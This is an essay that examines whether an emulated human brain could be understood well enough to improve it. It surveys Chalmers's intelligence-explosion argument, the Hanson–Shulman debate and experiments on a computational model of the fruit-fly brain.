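# Brain emulation as a route to self-improving AI: can a copied brain be understood well enough to be extended?

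## What would it mean to improve a mind by emulating a brain?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain in a computer model closely enough that the model behaves as that brain would, including over long periods. Some writers think that researchers, or the emulated mind itself, could search the model for the principles that make it intelligent, improve them, and use the better mind to find further improvements.

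### Copying a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal process that generates them. Suppose a system in state x(t) receives an input I, moves to the state x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and gives the output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system with rules F and G simulates the first if, when it starts in nearly the same state and receives the same inputs, its outputs stay within a set tolerance of the first's. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken strictly, this definition probably rules out brains, because a chaotic system drifts away from any copy whose starting state differs slightly. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, which requires only that the model's errors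 be smaller than the noise the brain already tolerates.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) draws the same distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The laboratory proposal needs an emulation because it relies on reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished system does what it does. A researcher who reverse-engineered the diary model would learn how a language model imitates a person, but the person's brain might work differently.

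Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an individual emulation, which keeps most of one person's memories and skills, from a "species generic" one, which has the full human range of behaviour and learning but need not resemble any particular person. The generic kind would probably be enough for finding principles of intelligence.

Making either kind involves two tasks. One is scanning, which means recording the state of a single brain, above all its connectome, the map of its neurons and the synapses through which they pass signals to one another. Laboratories do this on dead tissue, which they fix chemically, cut into sections tens of nanometres thick, and image with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct the errors. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter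 for the AI transition*, an essay on what emulation could contribute to AI safety, a full scan would produce about 10²¹ bytes of images, from which software would have to extract a few petabytes of wiring data. So far, complete connectomes exist only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest human sample that Zanichelli and colleagues list is about one cubic millimetre of cortex.

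The other task is to find the rules by which neurons compute and change, which a wiring diagram leaves out. Some of these rules govern how a neuron responds to incoming signals within milliseconds, and neuroscientists know them fairly well. Others, called update rules, govern how neurons and synapses change with experience. A synapse may strengthen or weaken for a second or so, or change more lastingly over minutes to hours. Over days to weeks, the brain grows some connections and prunes others. The slower the change, the less neuroscientists know about it, partly because imaging synapses in full detail destroys the tissue, so nobody can image the same brain this way before and after it learns something.

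A frozen emulation, a model whose synapses do not change, can process information but cannot learn. According to the essay on the AI transition, its behaviour would probably stay plausible for seconds or minutes at most. Researchers might still learn something about perception from it, but it could not do research on itself.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the Oxford workshop, thought the resulting white paper had neglected this second task. In a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, he objected that the paper dealt almost exclusively with gathering structural data and did not explicitly address system identification, the engineering term for inferring the inner rules of a black box. He considered system identification fundamental to working out how much detail an emulation needs.

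### Levels of description

A brain can be described at many levels of detail, and Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven. The finest levels describe quantum interactions and single molecules. Coarser levels describe proteins and chemical concentrations, then the electrical behaviour of patches of membrane, then spiking neural networks, in which a neuron is often little more than a device that sums its inputs and fires when the sum reaches a threshold. Still coarser models keep only the average activity of groups of neurons, or only the connections between whole brain regions. The coarsest level describes the algorithm, which is what information the system represents and what it does with it.

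As a brain model gets more detailed, the computing power it needs rises steeply, but it requires less understanding of what the brain's parts do. A molecular model can rely on well-known mechanics, but it has to simulate a huge number of molecules. To model a brain region by its function, someone first has to know what the function is.

A higher-level description is an abstraction only if it still reproduces the function of interest, and most ways of leaving out detail would break the system. Abstraction works when a system has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that large-scale events are insensitive to the details of small-scale ones. Computers have it, so a program's behaviour can be predicted by tracking ones and zeros instead of electric currents. A modeller who ignores the small eddies in a turbulent fluid, which lacks scale separation, gets the large flow wrong.

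It is an open question whether brains have a level below which details can be ignored, and which level that would be. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons could influence an animal's sensory decisions, so small disturbances sometimes spread. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected an emulation to need a level of detail somewhere between spiking networks and the chemistry inside neurons. Two hoped a higher level would be enough, and two thought models might have to include the states and positions of protein complexes, at least at first. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the necessary level of detail as unresolved.

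In principle, an emulation could work at any level of description above the atoms. The laboratory proposal also requires researchers to understand the emulation well enough to improve it. A network of 86 billion spiking neurons may be a perfectly good abstraction of the chemistry inside those neurons, but a researcher would know little more than before about what to change to make the network cleverer. The useful abstractions would have to be near the highest level of description, and a working emulation several levels below is little evidence that they exist in a form anyone can understand.

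According to Sandberg and Bostrom, an emulation requires a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts interact. They grant that researchers might know all of this without understanding how it produces intelligence. In practice, they add, researchers would need some functional understanding, if only to recognise which data matter.

### An adding circuit, copied and then understood

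A small electronic circuit illustrates the gap. It adds two 8-bit numbers (whole numbers from 0 to 255). Its makers left no plans, so an engineer traces its forty logic gates and the wires between them. Each gate takes two binary inputs and gives one output by a fixed rule. An AND gate gives 1 if both inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. She rebuilds the circuit in software, wire for wire. Because the copy works the same way inside, it gives the right answer for all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, including pairs that nobody ever tried on the original.

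Now someone wants to add 16-bit numbers. Using one copy of the circuit for the low eight bits and another for the high eight gives 255 + 1 = 0, because the low half overflows and nothing carries the overflow to the high half. To fix this, the engineer would have to connect a specific wire in the first copy to a specific point in the second, but her wiring list, though accurate, doesn't mark either one.

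So she studies the copy. The forty gates fall into eight groups of five, with the same pattern of wiring in every group. Then she tries ablation, which means removing or disabling a part of a system to see what it contributed. With the wire from the third group to the fourth cut, the circuit still gets 1 + 2 right but answers 0 to 4 + 4. The wire matters only when the third column of digits overflows. That suggests the method children learn for adding on paper, column by column from the right, carrying a one where necessary, with each group of gates handling one column. For column i, with digits aᵢ and bᵢ and an incoming carry cᵢ, the group computes

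sᵢ = aᵢ XOR bᵢ XOR cᵢ

cᵢ₊₁ = (aᵢ AND bᵢ) OR (cᵢ AND (aᵢ XOR bᵢ))

where sᵢ is a digit of the sum and cᵢ₊₁ is the carry for the next column. The first column, column 0, receives a carry of 0. To add 11 and 6, in binary 1011 and 0110, the columns from the right give 1, then 0 with a carry, 0 with a carry, 0 with a carry, and the last carry lands in an empty column as 1. The result is 10001, which is 17.

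Those two formulas are an abstraction of the circuit. They omit how the gates are arranged but reproduce everything the circuit does. They also hold for any number of columns, because a 16-bit adder is sixteen one-bit adders in a row.

The circuit is slow because each column has to wait for the carry from the one before. This adds about two gate delays per column, so the worst case is about 16 delays for eight columns and 128 for sixty-four. An engineer who knows what the carry is for can compute it another way. A column generates a carry if both its digits are 1 (call this gᵢ) and passes on an incoming carry if exactly one of them is (call this pᵢ). The carry into column 2 is then g₁ OR (p₁ AND g₀), which depends only on the original digits, so column 2 doesn't have to wait for column 1. A new circuit can combine these signals in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, which no part of the original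 does. This takes three rounds for eight columns and six for sixty-four.

Copying the circuit required a complete wiring list but no knowledge of what the circuit was for. Understanding it required a description general enough to cover circuits that nobody had built. That description made the faster carry possible, but designing it was a separate step.

The adder example makes the proposal look easier than it is. The adder's makers built it from identical stages, and the engineer already knew what addition is and could check any answer. If a program had reduced the circuit to fewer gates, the stages might no longer have been distinct, even though the sums were still correct. Nobody designed the brain in stages for someone to study later, and intelligence has no set of correct answers to check against, as arithmetic does.

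### Four ways to a greater intelligence

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce greater intelligence. He points out that brain emulation is not obviously extendible. Past a certain point, making an emulation more faithful only brings it closer to the original brain, just as a better copy of an 8-bit adder is still an 8-bit adder. Reaching greater intelligence therefore requires something in addition to copying, and there are four candidates.

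The simplest way to improve an emulation is to give it more and faster hardware. An emulation is software, so its owners might run it faster than a living brain and, as Shulman notes in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, could copy it cheaply. The blog post *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* describes a project whose emulated engineers cost less to run than human engineers cost to hire, so only the supply of computers limits the size of its workforce. Faster and more numerous emulations could change a great deal without making any single mind smarter. Chalmers does not count speed alone as intelligence.

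People could also change an emulation by trial and error, keeping whatever helps without learning why. This would work in a small way on the adder. Three of the five gates in the first column do nothing useful because that column never receives a carry. Someone who bypassed gates one at a time and rechecked the sums would discover this without knowing what a carry is. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who expects the makers of emulations to try many such shortcuts, checking that the emulated mind stays sane. Hanson was thinking of changes that improve efficiency. Changes that raise intelligence are harder to achieve, and testing for them takes longer than checking a sum.

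Emulated researchers might instead build an AI whose design isn't based on the brain. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, reason that since human brains can design AIs, an emulated brain presumably could too. Emulation would then supply labour, and no one, including the emulated researchers, would need to understand how the emulated brains work.

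The remaining route, and the subject here, is reverse engineering, which means finding the abstractions that account for a brain's intelligence and then extending or replacing them, as the engineer did with the carry. The other three routes matter here only where they help or hinder this one, for instance by supplying more researchers to look for the abstractions.

Brain emulation research could also produce an AI that is not itself an emulation. Someone who discovered how a region of cortex learns could build that principle into a new machine without reproducing the rest of the person. The result would be neuromorphic AI, which uses principles taken from brains without copying any one brain. (Engineers also use "neuromorphic" for brain-like computer chips, which are a separate matter.) Barrett and Baum equate neuromorphic AI with partial brain emulation, and give the example of a system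 with human patterns of cognition but without human motivations. Partial brain emulation is the slightly wider term, since it covers any model that captures some functional aspects of a brain but not the whole, as well as the knowledge needed to build one.

The larger claims for this route depend on recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own design and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. A 64-bit adder is no better than an 8-bit one at designing adders, and all the insight in that example came from the engineer. With a brain emulation, the engineer and the circuit could be the same system, but a change would speed up the next one only if it made the system better at understanding and redesigning itself. A better grasp of very large wiring diagrams might do that, though a better memory for faces probably would not.

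## How does the argument run, and who has made it?

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity would also outdo them at designing machines. It could therefore build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Chalmers turned this into an argument with explicit premises. In his version, brain emulation is evidence that human-level AI is possible, but it also raises the problem of how to get past that level.

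### From AI to AI+

Chalmers uses "AI" for an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades after that, and AI++ within further decades, provided that nothing such as a disaster or a decision to stop interrupts the sequence.

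For the step to AI, Chalmers relies mainly on emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that a system that behaves as a human does counts as AI. He also argued from evolution that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, people should be able to produce it too. But in his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, he gave that argument a secondary role, partly because nobody knows how lucky evolution was. Our own existence doesn't tell us, because any creatures able to ask the question must live where evolution succeeded, however rarely it does.

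The step from AI to AI+ is harder to make from an emulation. Chalmers argues that the step follows almost by definition if AI comes from an "extendible" method, so he only has to show that AI will come from one. Machine learning looks extendible to him because people could improve the learning algorithm or extend the learning process. He doesn't think the same of biological reproduction, which has made billions of human-level intelligences, because better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Emulation has the same limitation, since even a perfect copy of the most brilliant person alive would not be AI+.

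He avoids this problem by making a weaker claim. He argues that the method that produces AI need not be extendible if it soon leads people to another method that is. For emulation he suggests three familiar routes: emulated people might build AI+ themselves, people might modify emulated brains, or brain simulations might "greatly increase our understanding of the human brain and of cognitive processing in general", and that understanding might lead to AI+. The last is the laboratory proposal. Chalmers gives it one sentence here, without describing the experiments or explaining why they would succeed.

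### Emulate first, understand later

The AI researcher Igor Aleksander, one of the commentators, objected that understanding must come first. As Chalmers reports the objection, designing a system of greater than human intelligence would require complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. If Aleksander is right, anyone who had an emulation would still need to explain the mind.

Chalmers replied that brute-force emulation could produce human-level AI without much theoretical understanding, and that the understanding "could come later once one can experiment easily with the emulation". He added that artificial evolution and machine learning might reach AI by routes quite unlike human intelligence, and so would not require self-knowledge. This second point supports his general argument but not the laboratory proposal, which is about learning from brains.

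His first point is a good answer to the claim that understanding has to come before emulation, but it doesn't show that understanding would follow. Easy experiments would help, but researchers can run an experiment quickly and still not understand the result years later.

Still, Aleksander asked for more understanding than an improver would need. The engineer who sped up the adder had to know what the carry was for, but not how the gates worked inside. Similarly, a good account of working memory, and of whatever depends on it, might be enough to change a brain so that a person could keep more of a problem in mind at once. How much else depends on working memory is an empirical question, and the answer could favour either side.

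Other commentators doubted that there would be an emulation to experiment on. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield argued that uploading a brain to a computer would be very difficult because neurons adapt to new situations. Her objection matters especially for a laboratory, which would have little use for an emulation that could not adapt. Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate any time soon.

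Chalmers answers Plotnitsky mostly by allowing plenty of time. He thinks it more than likely that by 2100 people will be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He allows a second century for any remaining structure inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He calls these seat-of-the-pants estimates. Allowing until 2300 makes a working emulation much more plausible, but also leaves a long time for someone to build a different kind of AI first.

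The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen emphasised embodiment and suggested that an AI without values would eventually run out of direction and its growth would level off. Chalmers replied that, on Heylighen's own account, values come from a rich environment, which designers could provide by giving the AI a robot body or simulating its surroundings. A lack of values would probably be less of a problem for an emulation than for an AI built from scratch. In the original paper, Chalmers expects copies of people to keep their originals' basic values.

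Prinz, in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, complained that the argument "proves both too much and too little". Prinz argued that if the reasoning were sound, a singularity would already exist somewhere, and humans would probably be living in a simulation run by superintelligent beings, who might well destroy them before they became a threat. This is a reason to doubt that humans will reach AI++, but it doesn't challenge the step from copying a mind to improving one.

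### Climbing and leaping

Someone who accepts that people can build AI might still argue that human intelligence is a local maximum, meaning that more intelligent systems are possible but no series of small improvements leads from a human brain to any of them. If so, a project that altered an emulation a little at a time, keeping whatever helped, would get stuck near where it began.

Chalmers thinks this unlikely, because intelligence can vary in so many ways that there is probably some way to increase it. He adds that designers aren't limited to improving a design step by step. They can also notice a promising kind of design that is quite different from the current one and go straight to it, which he calls "hill-leaping".

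Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had described much the same ability two years earlier. His post *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between two observers of natural selection who are arguing about the first humans. The sceptic can't see how brains could design anything complicated in less than millions of years, since finding out whether a mutation is any good takes an enormous number of real-world tests. The believer replies that brains can use abstraction to learn something about designs they haven't examined from the few they have, and so skip to a much better one.

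Anybody with an emulation can change it and see what happens. Reverse engineering it to find the right abstraction would also let them predict the effects of changes that nobody has tried, including changes that make a brain worse until several are in place together. The faster carry in the adder was like that, because half of the new carry circuit would have been useless.

People have designed a great many machines in a few thousand years, and this record with machines in general supports those who think a copied brain could be understood well enough to be extended. But people have progressed furthest where they have found good abstractions, as they have for bridges and electric circuits, and so far they have designed no improved brains.

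### From one improvement to the next

One leap would give AI+, but Chalmers needs a series of leaps to get from there to AI++. He calls the first AI+ system AI₁, its creator AI₀, and the difference in intelligence between them δ. Each system AIₙ should then be able to create a system AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least δ. This would follow from his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

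The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that improvements can continue forever and still approach a limit if they shrink exponentially. Chalmers replied that his definitions already exclude steps smaller than a minimum size, δ. This answers the formal objection, but McDermott could still argue that the later steps will not happen. Chalmers had himself raised this possibility as the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. A 10% increase in intelligence might lead to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If gains kept halving, the total increase would never exceed about 21%. If every generation gained 10%, intelligence would increase a hundredfold within 49 generations.

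McDermott also objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers agreed that a single method probably wouldn't get from AI to AI++, but said his argument didn't require one. He argued that a small extension would be enough to reach AI+, and that more intelligent systems would find new methods. This seems right, and it makes the laboratory proposal easier to defend, since reverse engineering would only have to supply the early improvements. The systems it produced could abandon the brain's design if they found something better.

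Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is that small differences in ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. He compares Alan Turing with an average person, who would not have come up with the computer. This is weak evidence, because Turing is an extreme case and his talent was for computers. Nobody has yet redesigned a brain, so we don't know how much better at it a person of Turing's ability would be than an average person.

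Since intelligence may not be a single quantity, Chalmers also states the argument without it. He needs only some capacity G that is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more G can create systems with at least proportionately more G. If another capacity H, which people care about, rises with G, then amplifying G will increase H too. His example of G is programming ability. For an emulated brain, the obvious candidate is skill at analysing and altering emulated brains, and H might be the ability to do science more widely. But G could increase without H, since an emulation could become extraordinarily good at tracing circuits in cortex without becoming any better at chemistry.

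A teacher in Chalmers's audience at Berkeley offered him a parody. Suppose people could train a superteacher, better than any existing teacher at all kinds of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a teaching explosion. Chalmers found the comparison useful. It isn't clear that any extension of ordinary training would produce a superteacher. And a teacher who is 10% better may not have pupils who teach 10% better, because human brains may be able to absorb only so much.

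Chalmers notes that a defender of the original argument can say designing AI is different from teaching. For an unmodified emulation, the difference is small. It has a human brain's capacity to learn, and running it faster or educating it better would not raise that capacity. Minds of roughly human ability, biological or emulated, would have to find the early improvements.

Chalmers was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on the proportionality thesis. He suspects that the success of his arguments may depend largely on that thesis.

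### More researchers or better brains

Most writers who expect emulations to lead to rapid progress have had something other than reverse engineering in mind. One example is a November 2008 debate on the economist Robin Hanson's blog. Hanson described what he considered the most likely course for an intelligence takeoff in a post called *Emulations Go Foom*, and Carl Shulman replied with *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*.

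In the passages that Shulman's post quotes, Hanson imagines a project that starts selling emulated workers once they cost substantially less than the wages of people in some profession. While regulators and customers took months or years to get used to them, the developers would look for ways to run the emulations more cheaply. Hanson expects several orders of magnitude of savings to come easily, but further savings to soon become hard to find. He expects most of the savings to come from many small improvements. The developers would not have to know how the emulated workers think, because the workers would be valuable as cheap copies of skilled people.

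Shulman thought the project would do better to keep its emulated engineers and have them improve the emulation software. Thousands of human researchers, many of them not outstanding, would already have been making substantial progress. With a large share of a nation's server farms, the project could run millions of copies of its best people, and should advance much faster even if further progress had become harder. Each gain in efficiency would let the same computers run more researchers, so Shulman expected the feedback to be explosive if the project had enough hardware.

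Hanson objected in the comments under *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* that a project good at making emulations need not be good at making cheaper ones, and that anyone with money can invest in research. Shulman answered that he meant a project that alone had emulations cheap enough to replace researchers. It could turn money into research by renting computers, while its rivals had to hire people. They disagreed about who would profit and how quickly. On either view, most of the change comes from having more or cheaper workers, with minds much like those of the people whose brains were scanned.

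Yudkowsky wrote that he was shocked that Hanson thought ordinary ideas about productivity could cover improvements to the brain itself, as if a bigger prefrontal cortex were comparable to the computer mouse. A mouse helps a person get more done, whereas a change to the cortex might alter what that person can think of. Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion to run on what he called "brainware".

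He had in mind the split between humans and chimpanzees. In his dialogue, the sceptic expects chimpanzees to be about 95% as good as humans at trading ideas, because the two species share about that much of their genome. The believer thinks chimpanzees will fall hopelessly behind, but can only guess why. Perhaps slightly better machinery for abstraction allows much faster progress, or perhaps learning in childhood compounds. Hanson replied that the chimpanzees fell behind because useful genes can't cross between species. Ideas do spread between people, through imitation and communication, and this has limited any inventor's lead.

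Hanson's reply concerns how far one group can get ahead of others. It does not refute the suggestion that fairly modest changes to a brain once enormously expanded what its owner could design, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to improve an emulation. But evolution found those changes blindly, over millions of years, and the believer's list of guesses suggests that no one could say much about which ones mattered.

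Salamon discusses both possibilities in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) She argues that emulation is not a stable state. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated humans can design it faster, so a world with emulations will move on to AGI unless research somehow stops for good. A project with a four-year lead, and emulations running a thousand times faster than people, would have four thousand years of working time before its rivals caught up. Salamon wants to use that time to design careful safety measures, but the team could also spend some of it studying its own brains.

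She is less hopeful about what it would find there because, she says, a brain is probably not designed for modular self-improvement and looks a lot like "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that changing one part has unpredictable effects on others. She still thinks improvement is possible, because people can try variations in the brain's biology and education, as evolution did, and then copy any version that works. She also warns that edited brains can become inhuman fast.

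This argument only partly supports trial and error. Evolution varied genes, and each variant helped grow a whole new brain. An emulation starts as a copy of an adult brain, so an experimenter who wanted to try a different gene for cortical development would also need a model of that development. Variations in education are easier to try, but they run into the superteacher's difficulty. If the brain is as tangled as Salamon suggests, reverse engineering would be more valuable than trial and error, but also much harder.

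### Principles without a whole brain

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil centres his forecasts on reverse engineering the brain, but his method doesn't begin with a finished emulation. In a response to the biologist PZ Myers, quoted in Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers*, he describes a search for the brain's "principles of operation". It would draw on molecular studies of single neurons, scans of the connections between neurons, and studies of what clusters of neurons do. *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, a page of replies to sceptics about AI, describes a similar plan to capture the principles and then implement them on sufficiently powerful computers. In support, it cites accelerating progress in brain scanning, knowledge of the brain and efforts to model it. More data and better models would help, but they could accumulate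 for a long time before anyone extracted a principle good enough to build with.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* places whole brain emulation and brain-inspired AI on a scale of how closely developers copy the brain, according to the guide for *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. A very close copy would be a whole brain emulation. If developers copied only a few key insights, the resulting AI might be very unlike a human. The guide defines a "seed AI" as a modest AI that becomes an impressive one by improving its own architecture. Barrett and Baum's 2016 model counts a whole brain emulation as a possible seed. However, they have in mind an emulation that designs other AIs, which it could do even if no one understood its own architecture.

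Kurzweil's version is a problem for the laboratory proposal, because if people can find the principles by studying living and dead brains, they could build the improved machine without finishing an emulation. Salamon raises the related worry that the research needed for emulation would also speed up brain-like AI. An emulation would be useful as a laboratory only if it revealed something important that other ways of studying brains had missed.

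### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out the whole laboratory argument. The version below combines their claims in the form that seems hardest to refute, and adds the numbering.

1. People can make a working emulation of a human brain, one that learns.
2. Experiments on it will reveal abstractions that account for some of its intelligence.
3. People or emulations can improve on some of those abstractions and build a more intelligent system.
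4. The improved system will be better at finding and improving abstractions.
5. The difficulty of finding further improvements will not grow faster than the ability to find them.

Premise 1 has the most support. Chalmers defends it on a timescale of centuries, while Hanson, Shulman and Salamon assume that emulations will exist and reason from there. Greenfield and Plotnitsky give reasons to doubt it.

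Premise 2 has little support. Chalmers asserts it, most directly in his answer to Aleksander, but says little about why the experiments would succeed. Kurzweil agrees that brains have discoverable principles, though he expects to find them by a different method. The premise requires only some abstractions, so it could be true even if most of the brain stayed incomprehensible. Salamon's tangled code is still a reason to doubt it, because a badly tangled system may have no part that anyone can describe separately.

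Chalmers and Kurzweil support premise 3. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to produce the best possible mind, and Kurzweil expects engineers to build the brain's principles into machines. Salamon accepts that people could improve an emulation, but she would do it by trying variations, so her argument does not need premise 2.

Premise 4 is Good's original idea applied to brains, and both Chalmers and Yudkowsky defend versions of it. Success with premise 1 is no evidence that the builders of an emulation, or the emulation itself, could design a better mind, because the builders copy abilities that they didn't design and may not understand. If they had designed a mind as good as their own, it would be reasonable to think they were close to building a better one.

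The writers disagree about premise 5. Chalmers finds it plausible for minds in general but admits he has no conclusive argument. McDermott rejects it. Hanson expects savings in the cost of running emulations to become scarce quickly, while Shulman thinks enough computing hardware would make up for diminishing returns. Neither was discussing discoveries about how the mind works, which could be easier or harder to find than savings in running costs.

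The outcome would depend on which premise failed. If premise 2 failed, emulations could still supply a great deal of research labour, and people could still alter them by trial and error. If premises 1 to 3 held but premise 4 failed, reverse engineering would produce a better mind once, and the next improvement would be no easier than the last. If only premise 5 failed, successive improvements would slow down, perhaps well above the human level and perhaps just past it.

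## What can be done with an emulated brain that cannot be done with a living one?

Chalmers expected people to understand an emulated brain once they could easily experiment on it, but he didn't describe the experiments. Researchers would probably work as a programmer does on a faulty program, stopping it, looking at everything in memory, changing one thing and running it again. Nobody has an emulation of a whole mammal brain to do this with, but researchers have done parts of it with models of the fruit fly's brain and have used a different kind of model for experiments on mouse vision.

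### Why did the mouse turn left?

Suppose a researcher has a faithful emulation of a mouse brain, connected to a simulated body in a simulated maze. The mouse comes to a fork, hesitates and turns left, and the researcher wants to know why.

She begins by recording every variable in the emulation, including the voltage of each neuron and the strength of each synapse. The computer has to calculate these to run the emulation, so she only has to save them. In a living mouse she could record very little of this. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet captured single spikes, the brief pulses by which most neurons signal, from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*. The record in mice is about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain.

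Most of these large recordings use calcium imaging, in which neurons glow more brightly when they are active. This method typically takes one to thirty pictures a second, which is too slow to show individual spikes in many kinds of neuron. Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond, but only in hundreds or a few thousand cells. Chemical signals are even harder to follow, because the available sensors detect only a small fraction of the hundreds of substances that adjust how neurons behave. Researchers usually have to clamp the animal's head still, and the recording lasts minutes or hours.

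The researcher's complete recording will show many events just before the turn, most of them unrelated to it. To find the ones that mattered, she restores the state she saved half a second before the turn, changes one thing and runs the emulation again. If the model includes chance events, such as whether a synapse releases its transmitter, she reuses the same random numbers. Any difference between the two runs must then come from her change. Storage would not be a serious obstacle, because Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified model of a whole mouse brain would need one or two terabytes of memory, and a saved state can't be larger than that.

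A living mouse never returns to exactly the same state. By its second visit to the fork it has learned something from the first, and it may be more tired or less hungry. Experimenters therefore repeat a situation many times and average the results, which shows what usually matters but may not show what mattered on a particular visit.

Next she tries ablation. She silences one group of neurons, reruns the half second, then restores that group and silences another, until she finds a group whose silencing makes the mouse turn right. She can also copy a region's activity from a run in which the mouse turned right into the run in which it turned left. If the mouse now turns right, the difference in that region was enough to change the decision. The closest technique in living animals is optogenetics, which uses genes for light-sensitive proteins to make chosen neurons respond to light. It can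 switch cells on or off, but only those that genetic tools can target and light can reach. Nobody can copy a whole region's activity from one moment to another in a living brain.

Suppose these experiments lead her to a region of 50,000 neurons. She suspects that it tracks which arm of the maze most recently had food. She writes a short program that does only this, disconnects the 50,000 neurons, and sends the program's output to the rest of the brain in their place. If the mouse behaves as before, in this maze and in others she did not use when writing the program, she has an abstraction of that region, at least for finding food in mazes. Doing the same in a living brain would mean intercepting every nerve fibre that enters or leaves the region.

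She then tries an even simpler program, or moves to the neighbouring region, and continues until any further simplification changes the mouse's behaviour. The result depends heavily on what she tests. If she only watches the mouse look for food, she could remove its fear of cats without noticing. Two quite different programs might also pass all her tests. Even the simplest program that passes may be too complex for anyone to understand.

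### Silencing a fly's neurons one at a time

The nearest existing thing to this laboratory is a model of the fruit fly's central brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built it from the connectome of an adult fly, with 127,400 neurons, and from software predictions of which transmitter each neuron releases, which determine whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. Every neuron in the model follows the same two equations:

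T · dv/dt = g − (v − v₀)

τ · dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it is receiving. T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. When an upstream neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two cells if the connection is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and v returns to rest. By these equations, one spike arriving through 100 excitatory synapses raises v by about 4.3 millivolts at most. Since v must rise 7 millivolts above rest for the neuron to fire, other spikes have to arrive at about the same time.

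The value 0.275 is the model's only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues took the other constants from earlier work on flies and didn't train the model on any task.

The team tested the model on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. The team made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire at various rates. At 10 spikes a second, 45 neurons responded, and at 200 a second, 455 did. They then stimulated each of the 200 most responsive neurons alone to see whether MN9 fired. They also silenced each one while simulating the taste of sugar at eight strengths, to see whether MN9 fired less. They found 47 neurons that responded to sugar and could make MN9 fire, of which 14 also seemed to be necessary.

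Silencing a neuron usually made the most difference when the taste was weak. With a strong taste, other neurons could apparently do the same job, so silencing one neuron at a time will miss jobs that several neurons share. The number of combinations to test grows quickly, from 19,900 pairs among 200 neurons to about 8 billion among all the neurons in the model, so even in a computer, a researcher needs some idea of which ones to try.

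To check the model against real flies, the team used optogenetics to activate 106 types of neuron in the feeding region. The model had predicted that 11 of these types would make MN9 fire, and activating 10 of them did make the flies lift the proboscis. Of the other 95, only 4 did. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, but guessing that none would make the flies lift the proboscis would have been right about 92. Across all 164 predictions the team could test, 91% held. Excluding this screen, 84% held.

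Better evidence for the model comes from a test in which the team randomly shuffled the strengths of its connections. With the real strengths, a moderately strong sugar signal activated MN9 in every simulation. With shuffled strengths, it did so in only 1 of 100, which suggests that the result depended on the fly's actual connection strengths.

One experiment on grooming was similar to the procedure in the maze. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that can set off grooming. They have similar numbers of synapses onto it, 103 and 78, so a person reading the wiring diagram would expect both to activate it. In the model, only the better-connected group did so strongly, and calcium imaging in living flies gave the same result. To explain the difference, the team searched the model and found three inhibitory neurons that receive signals from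 the weaker group and connect to aBN1. When the team silenced those three in the model, the weaker group could activate aBN1 too. The team had not yet tested this explanation in flies.

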